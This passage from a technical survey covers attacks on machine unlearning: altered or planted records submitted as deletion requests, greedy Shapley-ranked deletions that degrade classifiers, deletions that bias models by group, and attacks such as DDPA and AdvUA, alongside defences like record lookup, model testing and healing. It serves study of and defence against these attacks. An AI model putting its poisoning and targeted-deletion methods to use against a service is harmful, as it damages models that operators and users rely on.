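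Each method's score is how often it would rate a random malicious image as further from its original than a random honest copy. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the attacker could change the images freely, most methods scored above 0.7. When the attacker limited the size of the changes, which made the attack only slightly weaker, scores often fell well below 0.5, meaning that the methods usually rated the malicious images as closer to the originals than the honest copies were. LPIPS did very well against the unrestricted attack but worst of all the methods against the restricted one.

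No threshold solves this, because an operator that accepts an ordinary compressed photo also accepts any malicious copy that differs less from the original. An attacker who has the original can measure the difference before sending anything.

### Planted data that passes every match

Even a perfect match does not show that a deletion is safe. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who contributes specially made images before training and later asks for exactly those images to be deleted. The hashes match because the attacker has not altered the images.

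The attacker makes the images with dataset condensation, a technique that compresses a large dataset into a few synthetic examples. It adjusts the synthetic images until their average features in a neural network match those of the real images. The synthetic images have correct labels and do not harm training. The attacker does not need to know the target model or the unlearning method.

In the most favourable case for the attacker, an accomplice at the model's developer gives the attacker the entire training set. For this case, Ma and colleagues planted 10 condensed images per class in CIFAR-10, or 0.2% of the data, and one per class in CIFAR-100. Before deletion, test accuracy was 89.5% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on CIFAR-100. The table shows test accuracy after the condensed images were deleted and after ordinary images were deleted. Amnesiac unlearning subtracts the weight changes that the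 operator recorded when the model trained on the deleted data. The first-order and second-order methods replace the influence of the deleted images with that of perturbed copies, and the second-order method also accounts for the curvature of the loss.

| Unlearning method | CIFAR-10, ordinary images | CIFAR-10, condensed images | CIFAR-100, ordinary images | CIFAR-100, condensed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
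| Gradient ascent | 89.4% | 69.8% | 63.4% | 41.8% |
| First-order | 89.3% | 67.4% | 63.0% | 35.6% |
| Second-order | 89.6% | 57.5% | 64.3% | 42.9% |
| Amnesiac | 86.0% | 10.3% | 47.4% | 3.2% |

An attacker who knows less about the training data does less damage, but the damage is often still large. When the attacker had access to 2% of CIFAR-10, deleting the condensed images reduced accuracy by 11 to 14 points more than deleting ordinary ones under the first three methods, and by 77 points under amnesiac unlearning. An attacker with no access can condense images from a similar public dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, this reduced accuracy by an extra 5 to 11 points under the first three methods when the planted images made up 1% of the data.

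Ma and colleagues attribute the damage to the information the model loses when it unlearns the condensed images. But their own results suggest that the rest of the data also contained this information. A CIFAR-10 model trained without any condensed images reached 89.7% accuracy, slightly more than the model trained with them, so full retraining after the deletion would have left accuracy practically unchanged. The approximate methods removed much more than the contribution of the deleted records, which makes this another case of over-unlearning, this time with genuine members of the training set.

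On CIFAR-10, five existing poison detectors found none of the condensed images, though they found 57.5% to 100% of the images from three ordinary backdoor attacks. Ma and colleagues suggest that an operator could instead raise an alarm when a record is unusually hard to unlearn, or when validation accuracy drops sharply after a deletion, but they did not test either idea. The first alarm might also go off for honest people with unusual records, so it should lead to a closer look rather than a refusal.

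### Using the request only to find the stored record

Near-duplicate matching fails because the operator passes the accepted file to the unlearning algorithm. Huang and colleagues propose that the operator instead search its stored training images for the closest match to the submitted picture and unlearn the stored image. Altered pixels then never reach the algorithm, and an honest requester can still send a compressed copy.

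Suppose a user of a photo service has uploaded 300 pictures and asks it to delete one, attaching a copy that her phone has compressed. The service compares the copy with her 300 pictures, finds the original and deletes it. The service would still delete the original if she had altered the copy to damage the model.

The search should cover only the requester's own records. Otherwise someone could have another person's picture deleted by submitting a similar one. The search also needs a limit on how much a match may differ from the submitted picture, because even an image of random pixels has a closest match. If nothing is close enough, the service can show the requester her stored pictures and let her choose. If records have permanent identifiers linked to accounts, the service doesn't need to compare pictures.

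Preprocessing complicates the search if the operator has kept only the processed data. A photograph cropped and shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels will be too different from the original file to compare directly. The operator can first run the submitted copy through the same processing, if it has kept the old version of the software and the processing has no random steps. An identifier assigned when the data arrives is more reliable, as long as every copy and derived record keeps it. Cropping and rotation may have turned a single photo into several training records, and the operator has to find them all to delete the photo properly.

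Lookup does not stop the attack with condensed images, because the stored record is the harmful one. It also does not stop a requester from picking genuine records whose removal damages the model. If a request names a person or topic instead of a record, the operator may have nothing definite to look up.

### Operators that no longer hold the data

The hosting service that Hu and colleagues describe cannot check deletion requests against the training data because it never had that data. Other operators may have deleted the raw files after training to protect privacy or save space. Keeping every file just to verify later requests would undo that privacy protection.

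An operator with only a list of hashes can still confirm that a submitted file is identical to one it trained on. A match rules out an altered copy, but not planted data such as the condensed images, so unlearning the file may still damage the model. If the file does not match, the operator cannot simply reject the request, because a person who has lost the original file still has the right to erasure. If the model's developer still has the data, the operator can pass the request to the developer for lookup or retraining, though this adds some delay and cost.

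Membership inference estimates from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in the training set, so it needs no stored copy. But Hu and colleagues note that it takes heavy computation, is often inaccurate and works poorly on models that generalise well. It may well also mistake a slightly altered copy of a training record for a member of the training set. Hu and colleagues consider general anomaly detection ineffective too, because the service has no comparable training data from which to learn what normal requests look like.

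Their remaining recommendation is to monitor the model's performance closely. An operator can do better by testing each updated model before release and keeping the previous version until the new one passes. A test set is enough for this and would clearly reveal the strongest attacks. The operator should break down the results by class, because Huang and colleagues could also target a single CIFAR-10 class, reducing its accuracy by 17 to 94 points while the other classes lost less than 10.

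The alarm also has to allow for ordinary variation. After honest requests for ten images, the CIFAR-10 model's test accuracy had a standard deviation of almost 4 points, so a small drop after one deletion is weak evidence of an attack. If the updated model fails the test, the operator can discard the update but must still handle the deletion request. Without the training data, the operator can't retrain the model or tell whether the requester altered the record.

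## Estimating the damage from selective deletion under full retraining

Suppose an operator has kept its training data, looks up every record a requester names, and fully retrains the model after each deletion. Altered copies then do no harm, and there is no compute-saving update rule to exploit. But the requester still chooses which genuine records disappear, and because the new model learns only from what is left, it can be much worse than the old one even though the unlearning was perfect.

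In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) study how much deletion requests can degrade a model. They assume a requester who wants to make the model as bad as possible, instead of assuming random deletions, as is usual.

### Measuring what a requester achieves

The requester has a budget of k deletions and makes them one at a time, and the operator updates the model after each. Let θ⁰ be the original model, θᵏ the model after k deletions, and err(θ) the share of new inputs that a model misclassifies. The requester's utility is

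$$\mathrm{util} = \mathrm{err}(\theta^k) - \mathrm{err}(\theta^0).$$

A requester whose deletions raise the model's error from 12% to 17% has a utility of 0.05. Any other measure can replace the error, such as how differently the model treats men and women. Since training sets vary by chance, Cianfarani and Cohen compare requesters by expected utility, the average over possible training sets.

Adaptive requesters respond to each model update and can also break deletion guarantees. Nonadaptive requesters may look at the original model, but then fix the whole order of deletions. In one of the paper's examples, Alice first decides against deletion, then requests it weeks later when an updated chatbot starts repeating her personal information. Bob can't react to an update this way because the company handles all requests together before it publishes its final model.

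Requesters also differ in what they know about other people's data. An individual requester scores each record using only that record and the published models, and the record with the highest score is deleted first. Participants in a medical study who have never met would act like this. A collective requester can use the whole training set to choose which records to delete. Cianfarani and Cohen give the example of a guild of romance novelists whose members vote on whether to withdraw their books. One person with a copy of a public training set also counts as a collective requester, because the term refers to what the requester knows.

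### Why the best attack is a knapsack problem

To compare the best requesters of each kind, Cianfarani and Cohen use a simple learning problem. Inputs fall into m groups, called subpopulations. All inputs in a group have the same label, 0 or 1, and the labels of different groups are independent. Group i makes up a share p_i of all inputs. If the training set has N records on average, the number from group i, n_i, follows a Poisson distribution with mean p_i N and standard deviation √(p_i N).

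The best a learner can do here is to memorise the label of every group in its training set and guess on the rest. A single record is enough to learn a group's label, so deleting all but one of a group's records changes nothing. Once the last record is gone, the retrained model guesses on that group and is wrong half the time. The requester's utility is therefore

$$\mathrm{util} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i\ \text{fully deleted}} p_i.$$

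Choosing which groups to delete is a knapsack problem. The classic version is to choose among items with different weights and values to pack the most value into a knapsack with limited capacity. Here the items are groups, a group's weight is its number of training records, its value is its share of the inputs, and the capacity is the deletion budget.

Suppose a training set has about 1,000 records and the requester can delete 100. Group A has 70 records and makes up 8% of inputs, while groups B and C have 50 records and 5% of inputs each. Deleting A, the most valuable single group, adds 4 percentage points of error and leaves 30 deletions, too few to remove B or C. Deleting B and C instead uses all 100 deletions and adds 5 points.

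On average, a group's share of the inputs matches its share of the training set, so a collective requester with many small groups to choose from can raise the error by roughly half the share of the data it deletes. Deleting 10% of the records, for example, adds about 5 percentage points. The requester can do somewhat more damage by picking groups that happen to have few records. Deleting 10% of the records at random would almost never remove all 50 records of group B.

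An individual requester knows how common each group is but not how many records each has in this training set. The requester finds out only by deleting a group's records until the model's accuracy on that group falls. This is a stochastic knapsack problem, in which an item's weight becomes known only after the item goes into the knapsack.

### What knowing the whole training set adds

A case with two groups shows how much this missing information can matter. Each group makes up half of the inputs, the training set has N = 10,000 records on average, and the requester can delete k = 5,000. Each group then has 5,000 records, give or take about 70. If one has 4,960 and the other 5,030, a requester who deletes the first group succeeds with 40 deletions left over. A requester who picks the second runs out of deletions while 30 of that group's records are still in the training set, and the model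 stays as accurate as before.

For large N, each group has about an even chance of fitting within the budget, and the chance of deleting both is close to zero. Removing one group makes the model guess on half of the inputs, which raises the error from about 0 to 1/4.

- A collective requester checks which group is smaller. It fails only if both are over budget, which happens with probability 1/4, so its expected utility is 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16.
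- An individual requester has to pick a group blindly and is right half the time, so its expected utility is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8.

The ratio is 3/2. The collective requester leaves a model that is 81.25% accurate on average, compared with 87.5% for the individual requester.

Watching the model doesn't help the individual requester in this case. While the requester is still deleting its first group, it learns only that some records remain, and each deletion it makes leaves the other group harder to finish. Cianfarani and Cohen prove that switching groups is never better, so the ratio of 3/2 also holds between adaptive requesters. The gap may be larger for other learning problems, since the paper gives no upper limit.

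### When watching the model helps

With three groups, an individual requester can gain a little by adapting. In the paper's example, two groups make up about 41% of inputs each and the third 18%, with 50 training records on average and a budget of 40 deletions. The requester starts with one of the large groups. If that takes few deletions, enough of the budget probably remains for the other large group; otherwise, the small group is the safer target. The best rule of this kind achieves about 1.064 times the expected utility of the best fixed order.

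Cianfarani and Cohen found this example with a computer search over simple threshold rules, so the largest possible gap could be bigger. The shares printed in the proof (0.41, 0.42 and 0.18) add up to 1.01. The search that produced the figure covered only cases with two equal groups, so they presumably meant 0.41 for both.

Under full retraining, the gap is exactly 1 for collective requesters, so adapting gains them nothing. The final model depends only on which records remain, not on the order of deletions or the models published in between. A requester who has the whole training set can therefore work out in advance which k records would do the most damage and request their deletion in any order. This holds for every dataset, training algorithm and performance measure.

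An operator could not limit the damage from the best collective requester by batching requests or keeping intermediate models private. That requester has unlimited computing power, though, and real ones have to rely on rules of thumb.

### How much accuracy chosen deletions cost an image classifier

To attack a real classifier, Cianfarani and Cohen rank records by how much they contribute to its accuracy. The simplest way to measure this is to remove one record, retrain, and see how much accuracy falls. But if a training set contains two nearly identical pictures, removing either one changes almost nothing, so both look worthless. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Data Shapley*, proposed a measure that averages a record's contribution over all possible subsets of the other data. If h(S) is the accuracy of a model trained on the subset S, the Shapley value of record j among n records is

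$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{j\}} \frac{h(S \cup \{j\}) - h(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

Computing this exactly would mean training a model on every subset. Cianfarani and Cohen instead compute it for a nearest-neighbour classifier on the neural network's internal features, for which there is a fast exact method.

They trained ResNet18, a common image classification network, on 25,000 images from CIFAR-10. The original model was roughly 88% accurate. They then deleted 9,000 images, or 36% of the training set, in batches of 1,000, and averaged the results over four trials. After full retraining, test accuracy was:

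- 83.2% with random deletions
- 81.6% when the requester ranked all images once and deleted the most valuable first
- 62.7% when the requester recomputed the ranking after each batch

Two other requesters ranked images by the model's loss or by how easily an attacker could tell that the image had been in the training set. Both ended below 84%, and adapting made almost no difference to them. Deleting records that are hard to unlearn does not necessarily harm the model either. In *Challenging Forgets* (2024), full retraining gave 94.04% test accuracy without the hardest sets and 94.17% without random sets.

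The proof that collective requesters gain nothing from adapting compares the best possible requesters. Neither Shapley ranking is the best possible, so the difference of almost 19 points between them does not contradict the proof. Both rankings are greedy, meaning that they select whichever record looks most valuable at the moment.

Cianfarani and Cohen use a training set of three records to show how a greedy ranking can fail. One record belongs to group a, which makes up 1/3 of inputs, and two belong to group b, which makes up 2/3. All three have a Shapley value of 1/6. With one deletion, the best choice is the record from group a, which raises the error by 1/6. A requester who ranks records by Shapley value breaks the tie at random and picks that record only a third of the time, so the expected increase in error is 1/18.

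The same example shows why recomputing values after each deletion helps. With two deletions, the best choice is to remove both records of group b, which raises the error by 1/3. A fixed ranking selects both only a third of the time, and its expected gain is 4/18. If the requester recomputes after deleting one record of group b, the value of the other rises from 1/6 to 1/3, so the requester deletes it next. The expected gain is then 5/18, still short of the optimum of 6/18. The same probably holds for similar pictures in a large dataset, because the last few of a kind become valuable once the others are gone.

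A requester with the whole training set could do this recomputation itself, retraining after each simulated deletion, and then submit the resulting list of deletions in a fixed order. So the 62.7% result does not depend on the operator publishing its updated models.

The experiment is weak evidence about attackers who lack the training set. The individual version of the Shapley requester computed its values from the other 25,000 training images in CIFAR-10, as a stand-in for the training data it could not see, and did less damage than random deletion. Cianfarani and Cohen attribute this to noise from using a single stand-in dataset. *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) describes a version of Shapley values that takes the expected value over the data distribution instead, which might well make an individual requester stronger.

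### The same requests under approximate unlearning

Cianfarani and Cohen repeated the experiment with two approximate methods. One of them, Relabel, gives the deleted images random labels and trains the existing model a little further. The results were broadly similar to those of full retraining, and the adaptive Shapley requester again did by far the most damage.

The other method, SCRUB, trains a copy of the model to behave like the original on the retain set but not on the forget set. Accuracy rose after the first batch, probably because the extra training improved the model, and then fell only slightly or not at all. The fixed Shapley ranking had no visible effect on accuracy even after 9,000 deletions. The adaptive ranking did more damage after about 3,000 deletions, but much less than under full retraining.

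SCRUB's retained accuracy may reflect good protection, or it may mean that SCRUB does not remove the data's full influence. If full retraining without these images gives a much less accurate model, a method that keeps the accuracy has not reproduced full retraining. An operator should check which explanation is correct before relying on SCRUB to withstand hostile requests.

### Applying the estimate to a real service

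Cianfarani and Cohen call their results a proof of concept. They used one architecture and one dataset, and approximated the Shapley values. Their theory treats adaptivity and collectivity as all or nothing, whereas a real group might know part of the training set or see only recent updates. They also left out countermeasures, such as collecting new data to replace what was deleted.

Their requester can also delete any record. On a service that checks identities, people can delete only their own data, so deleting the most damaging 9,000 of 25,000 images would require nearly all the owners of those 9,000 to cooperate. A group that controls 36% of the data, but not the most valuable 36%, would do less damage unless it had planted its records for this purpose.

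An operator can estimate its exposure by repeating the experiment on its own data. It decides what share of the records a group of related accounts could plausibly control, deletes records from such accounts in the recomputed order, and compares the retrained model with one retrained after the same number of random deletions. Because the ranking is greedy, the result is a lower bound on the damage the best requester could do with those accounts. This takes many training runs, so operators of large models may have to try it on a smaller version first.

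### Deletions concentrated in one demographic group

Overall accuracy can hide serious damage to particular groups of people. Even honest deletion requests are probably spread unevenly across groups, since surveys have linked concern for privacy to income, education and place of residence. A hostile requester could make the distribution much more uneven.

Researchers have several ways to measure whether a model treats groups equally. Demographic parity compares how often the model gives a certain prediction for each group. Disparate impact is the ratio of the rates at which two groups get a favourable decision, with 1 as the ideal. Equalized odds compares people who have the same true outcome. If h(X) is the model's prediction, Y the true outcome and S the group, the absolute equalized odds difference is

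$$\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} \left| P(h(X)=1 \mid S=a, Y=y) - P(h(X)=1 \mid S=b, Y=y) \right|.$$

Suppose a bank's model approves 80% of reliable borrowers in group a and 70% in group b. It also approves 20% of unreliable borrowers in group a and 10% in group b. Both differences between the groups are 10 percentage points, so the measure is 0.10.

The effects were modest in early experiments. In *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained small neural networks to predict income, bank customers' decisions and reoffending, then deleted half of the data from one group, defined by sex, race or age. Plain retraining changed four fairness measures only weakly, and accuracy always changed by less than 5%. Sharded training gave the best disparate impact in nine of ten cases, but only when the operator had put the records most likely to be deleted into the same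 shards. This requires knowing in advance which group will leave.

Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Machine Unlearning*, deleted data from racial minorities or majorities in three datasets and retrained simple linear classifiers. Only 10% of the records in Adult, an income-prediction dataset, come from the minority, so deleting 10% of the training set can remove practically the whole group. Yet overall accuracy was 82.1% before deletion and 82.2% after full retraining, so it reveals little about this kind of damage. Selective deletion doesn't always harm fairness, since the equalized odds of ordinary models on Adult improved as minority records were deleted, perhaps because some of those records were outliers.

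Oesterling and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which a group leaves, the model gets worse for those who remain, and more of them leave. To counter this, they add a penalty for unequal treatment to the training objective. Full retraining with this penalty gave fairer models than ordinary retraining, but on Adult the results became erratic when few minority records were left, because the penalty needs data from both groups.

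Larger effects appeared when the deletions depended on both the group and the answer the model should learn. In *Unlearning Under Imbalance*, Orsingher, De Min and colleagues (2026) created 4,000 fictitious people with portraits and personal details, and trained two models that answer questions about images. They balanced the data so that a face gave little clue to a person's politics or wealth, then deleted half the people in one narrow group and retrained. The gap in the table is the difference in demographic parity, in percentage points, measured on faces the model had not seen in training. Accuracy is the share of correct answers about the people who stayed in the data.

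| Model | People deleted | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Half of right-wing men | 4.25 | 30.42 | 67.2% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Half of adults with low net worth | 4.35 | 17.65 | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| Idefics3-8B | Half of right-wing men | 7.08 | 22.00 | 64.8% | 60.8% |
| Idefics3-8B | Half of adults with low net worth | 0.78 | 12.99 | 65.0% | 64.0% |

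Arithmetic explains much of the difference from the earlier studies. Suppose a dataset contains 200 men, half of them right-wing. Deleting 100 men at random leaves about half of the rest right-wing. Deleting 50 right-wing men leaves only 50 right-wing men out of 150, and a model can learn that a male face makes right-wing views less likely. Zhang et al. and Oesterling et al. deleted at random within a group, which leaves such proportions roughly unchanged. A requester who wants to bias a model would choose records by both sex and political views.

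Full retraining reproduces this bias because the bias is a real pattern in the remaining data. Orsingher and colleagues also tested approximate methods, and several had smaller gaps. Their own method reduced the gap for right-wing men on Qwen to 0.18 points, but the model still answered 34.8% of questions about the deleted people correctly, compared with 17.2% after full retraining.

However, approximate unlearning does not reliably avoid the problem. In *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026), two approximate methods left an image model completely unable to recognise one group, and the demographic parity gap grew from 0.73 to 0.97 with one method and 0.96 with the other. The method with the highest accuracy on the remaining data also shifted the most error between groups. An operator therefore needs to compare accuracy and predictions before and after a deletion for each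 group, and for combinations of group and outcome where it has enough data.

### Data strikes

People can also use selective deletion to put pressure on a company. In *Data Leverage*, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2020) call this a data strike, in which people withhold or delete their data so that an organisation has less to train and run its systems on. Strikers can target one part of a service, for example by making film recommendations worse for a single genre. To judge whether a strike would work, Vincent and colleagues suggest using learning curves, which show how a model's performance depends on the amount of training data.

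Cianfarani and Cohen say their work measures how effective such strikes could be at their strongest. Under their definitions, a well-organised strike is the same as a collective attack. Strikers may be trying to win better pay for their data, and coordinated deletions could even remove harmful behaviour from a model. An operator cannot tell from the drop in accuracy why the strikers deleted their data or whether the deletions removed harmful behaviour.

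Operators have little legal protection against strikes, and probably shouldn't have more. Each striker may send a single honest request for their own data, which is hard to call excessive. The Council's draft "abusive intention" ground probably wouldn't fit either, since strikers usually want something in return. An operator that can't do without a group's data can collect replacements from other people, or negotiate.

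## Testing approximate unlearning against deliberately chosen deletions

Full retraining is too slow for many operators, so they use approximate unlearning, which gives a hostile requester another way to do harm. Deleting certain records might barely affect a fully retrained model, but an approximate update can still remove them badly, and the requester can search for records where this happens. Huang and colleagues exploited approximate updates with altered records that were never in the training set, but most of the attacks below need only genuine training records.

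### Why an update is less accurate for some records

Many approximate methods build on influence functions, which estimate how the weights would change if training had left out certain records. Let θ be the current weights, N the number of training records, D_u the forget set and L the loss. The update is

$$\theta' = \theta + \frac{1}{N} H^{-1} \sum_{z \in D_u} \nabla_\theta L(\theta; z).$$

The Hessian H measures how sharply the average training loss curves around θ. The estimate is accurate as long as the deletion barely changes this curvature.

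Suppose a model predicts the price of apples as θ euros per kilogram. Its training set has 99 records of 1 kg sold for €1, and one faulty record of 10 kg sold for nothing. Least-squares training gives θ ≈ 0.50. If someone deletes the faulty record, full retraining gives exactly 1, but the influence update gives only about 0.75, so the unlearned model underprices apples by a quarter. If someone deletes an ordinary record instead, the update and retraining differ by only about 0.00001. The update fails on the faulty record because it uses the curvature of the old training set, and that record supplied about half of that curvature.

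In this example the update doesn't go far enough. In a neural network the curvature of the loss also varies with the parameters, so an update can overshoot and ruin the model.

### Searching for the most harmful forget set

Let A be the records an attacker can ask to delete, k the number of deletions, U the unlearning method, and J the harm the attacker wants, such as the error on certain inputs. The attacker's problem is

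$$\max_{D_u \subseteq A,\ |D_u| \le k} J\big(U(\theta, D, D_u)\big).$$

There are about 5 × 10⁴⁹ ways to choose 25 records out of 1,000, so an attacker cannot try them all. *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces each yes-or-no choice about deleting a record with a weight between 0 and 1. The attacker gradually improves the weights by following the gradient of J, then deletes the records whose weight is at least 0.5.

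A cheaper way is to assume that the harm changes in proportion to a small change in the weights. Under the influence update, each record then gets a score

$$s(z) = \frac{1}{N}\, \nabla J(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta; z),$$

which estimates how much deleting z would increase the harm. The attacker picks the k records with the highest scores. Computing the scores takes access to the weights, or a substitute model that behaves similarly.

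Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on how far full retraining can move the weights. It applies to strongly convex losses, which have a single lowest point and curve upwards everywhere by at least some amount M. If the loss on a record never changes faster than G per unit of weight change, then

$$\|\theta_r - \theta\| \le \frac{2G}{M} \cdot \frac{|D_u|}{N},$$

where θ_r stands for the retrained weights. Deleting 25 of 50,000 records can therefore move them by at most 0.001 × G/M. If an approximate update moves the weights further than the limit, it has certainly overshot. The losses of neural networks aren't convex, so operators of neural networks have to measure the difference instead.

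### Making the model misclassify one chosen picture

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, study an attacker who asks the operator to correct some training images, citing poor quality or privacy, and supplies replacements in which each pixel differs from the original by at most 8/255 of its range. The attacker wants the updated model to mistake a particular picture of a bird for a dog.

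On CIFAR-10, with edits to 6% of the training images, the attack succeeded about 76% of the time under the first-order method, 87% under amnesiac unlearning and 79% under unrolling SGD, which adds back the gradients of the deleted data to undo their effect on training. Random edits of the same size had almost no effect under the first-order method and unrolling SGD. An attacker who had to prepare the edits on a different network succeeded 43% to 93% of the time when editing 8% of the images.

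Sharded training did not prevent the attack. With edits in three of five shards, the attack succeeded 75% of the time when 6% of the images were edited and 97.5% of the time when 10% were. Sharded training unlearns exactly, so an error in the update can't explain this. The operator retrained on images that the attacker had altered, which is ordinary data poisoning carried out through correction requests. Qian and colleagues note that the same framework covers complete deletion, but their experiments use edits. An operator that never trains on replacements supplied by requesters isn't exposed to the attack that uses edits.

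For operators that do accept corrections, they propose a defence. After the update, the operator computes the gradient of each record and finds the most central records of each class. It then unlearns records whose gradients are unlike the rest of their class. On Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training pictures of dogs and fish, this reduced the attack success rate under the first-order method from 65–100% to zero. The defence preserved accuracy only against the larger attacks, although they report that it preserves accuracy in general. Accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.5% with edits to 10% of the images, but fell from 88.6% to 82.7% with edits to 4%. The defence might also remove the influence of honest people whose pictures are unusual.

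In the later work on static and sequential attacks, the static attacker can select whole records for deletion or edit them. The sequential attacker owns no training data and tampers with other people's requests as they arrive. At each step, the attacker sees the current model and the next request, then decides whether to interfere, for instance by turning a deletion into a slight edit of the record. The attacker tries to move the model towards a target model while altering only a few important requests to avoid notice. Zhao and colleagues treat this as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The attacker must control the channel between requester and operator. The operator can guard against that by confirming with the requester which record to delete.

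### Planting groups of records and choosing the target later

*Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents the Dynamic Delayed Poisoning Attack (DDPA). The attacker plants records before training and later selects some of them for deletion, without editing anything. The attacker sees no other training data but knows the architecture, the training process and the weights at the time of the request.

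DDPA lets attackers plant data before deciding what the model should get wrong, a choice they usually have to make in advance. The planted records form several groups, and deleting a group pushes the weights in a direction the attacker has already calculated. The attacker spreads these directions as evenly as possible, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Once the attacker has picked a target, deleting the right combination of groups moves the weights towards it. The choice of target is limited, because n directions spread this way span only n − 1 dimensions, while a neural network has millions of weights.

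The plan works only if each deletion pushes the weights where the attacker expects. A neural network's loss has many dips and bumps, which make the push unpredictable. DDPA therefore looks for group centres around which the loss is nearly convex, meaning bowl-shaped, and finds them with what Zhou and colleagues call convex polyhedral approximation:

1. Take a region of weight space with flat sides, whose corners correspond to the candidate group centres.
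2. Find the convex envelope of the loss there, which is the highest convex function that never rises above the loss. At any point, its height is that of the highest flat surface that passes under the loss throughout the region.
3. Measure the largest gap between the loss and its envelope, and adjust the centres to make the gap as small as possible.

For example, the curve (w² − 1)² has dips at w = −1 and w = 1 and a bump of height 1 between them. Its envelope is flat at height 0 under the bump, so the gap at w = 0 is 1. An attacker would want centres in a region like the one beyond w = 1, where the curve bends upwards and the gap is zero.

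In the main test, the planted data made up 5% of CIFAR-100. The attack success rate rose from 0% before the deletion to between 88% and 92% after it under four approximate methods. Test accuracy under the first-order method fell from 48.3% to 44.1%, a drop that an operator could easily mistake for the normal effect of a large deletion. Before the deletion, the classifier scored about 97% on its training data but only 48.3% on test data, so it had memorised much of the training set and may have been unusually sensitive to deletions.

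DDPA still succeeded 89.7% of the time under sharded training, so most of its effect must come from the planted data that remains after the deletions. A more accurate unlearning method would not remove that effect.

### Making the model easier to fool

A classifier that is accurate on ordinary pictures can still fail when someone deliberately makes a very slight change to a picture. Adversarial training makes a model more robust by including such altered pictures in training. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2024) show in *Rethinking Adversarial Robustness in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* that deletions can undo this protection for chosen pictures. Their attack, AdvUA, only selects which records to delete.

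For each target picture, the attacker deletes training pictures that the network represents in a similar way. This leaves the model with little data near the target from which to learn the boundary between classes. Among these similar pictures, AdvUA prioritises those that lie in the direction in which a small change to the target raises the loss fastest, because the attacker will later push the target in that direction.

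The targets were CIFAR-10 pictures that an adversarially trained model had classified correctly. After 100 deletions per target with the first-order method, small pixel changes fooled the model on about 88% of the targets. Deleting random pictures was much less effective, and deleting each target's 100 nearest neighbours was only slightly better. The attack also works through a substitute model. On ImageNet, using networks without adversarial training, changes computed on one network fooled another 61% of the time without any deletions and 96% after 30 deletions per target.

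A hundred pictures are 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 training set, but the attacker needs a separate hundred for each target. The attacker in these tests could also request the deletion of any training record. On a service that checks identities, the attacker would have to own the target's neighbours, perhaps by uploading similar pictures before training.

With sharded training and 50 deletions, the success rate was still around 66%. As with DDPA, part of the damage must come from the missing data. Fully retraining one large model might do less damage, because each sharded model learns from only a fraction of the data and may depend more on the deleted neighbours.

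Zhao and colleagues found that the deletions can also help someone copy a model by querying it. With 100 queries, the deletions raised the copy's accuracy from 45% to 86%. But the model was a tiny classifier of iris flowers, and with 400 queries the gain was only 6 points.

### Making the model's confidence misleading

Many systems use a model's confidence to decide what happens next. A hospital might send only uncertain scans to a doctor. In *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (2025), by Qian, Zhao and colleagues, the attacker chooses records to delete but doesn't edit any. The deletions make the model too confident or not confident enough on chosen inputs, while its predicted labels stay the same. An overconfident model would keep difficult scans from the doctor, and an underconfident one would send too many.

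The attacker searches for a forget set whose combined update points as closely as possible in the direction that distorts confidence. An extra term keeps the model's confidence on the target similar to its confidence on ordinary pictures with the same predicted label, so that the target does not stand out.

The main measure is expected calibration error. It sorts n predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

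$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\, \big|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\big|.$$

If a model is 90% confident on 100 pictures and gets 70 right, the error for that bin is 0.20.

On CIFAR-10, using the model's ordinary output probabilities, the calibration error was 0.100 before any deletion, 0.100 after random deletions and 0.338 after chosen ones. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the figures were 0.139, 0.191 and 0.353. With isotonic regression, which readjusts a trained model's confidence, chosen deletions raised the error only from 0.157 to 0.190 on ImageNet-100 but still more than doubled it on CIFAR-10, from 0.096 to 0.206. Forget sets designed for the first-order method also worked against five other methods, including sharded training.

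An operator who compares only the predicted labels before and after an update will miss this attack. Measuring calibration as well requires no data beyond a labelled test set, but the average may not reveal damage limited to a few targets.

### Replacing deleted records with similar ones

*How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak, 2025) describes attackers by how many records they can have deleted, how freely they can choose them, and what they know. A system-agnostic attacker has no access to the model, an output-aware attacker sees its answers, and a parameter-aware attacker sees its weights before and after unlearning. A blind attacker knows nothing about the training set, while stronger attackers know it or have added records to it. Honest users' requests arrive between the attacker's and could strengthen or disrupt the attack, but nobody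 has tested which.

Their defence, "healing", replaces each deleted record with a similar one. The operator sets aside some real records before training. When someone deletes a record, the operator adds the most similar of these to the retain set and trains the unlearned model a little further. Alternatively, the operator can find "twins" in advance for the records that matter most or are most likely to be deleted.

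The defence has several costs:

- **Less training data.** The experiments set aside 30% of the data. The CIFAR-10 model was 91.5% accurate as a result, compared with 95.3% for one trained on everything. On the handwritten digits of MNIST there was no loss.
- **More computation.** The longer version of healing needed between half and two-thirds as many passes over the data as full retraining.
- **Weaker forgetting.** A replacement that resembles the deleted record brings back some of what the model was supposed to forget, which Jasiorski and colleagues acknowledge as a paradox.
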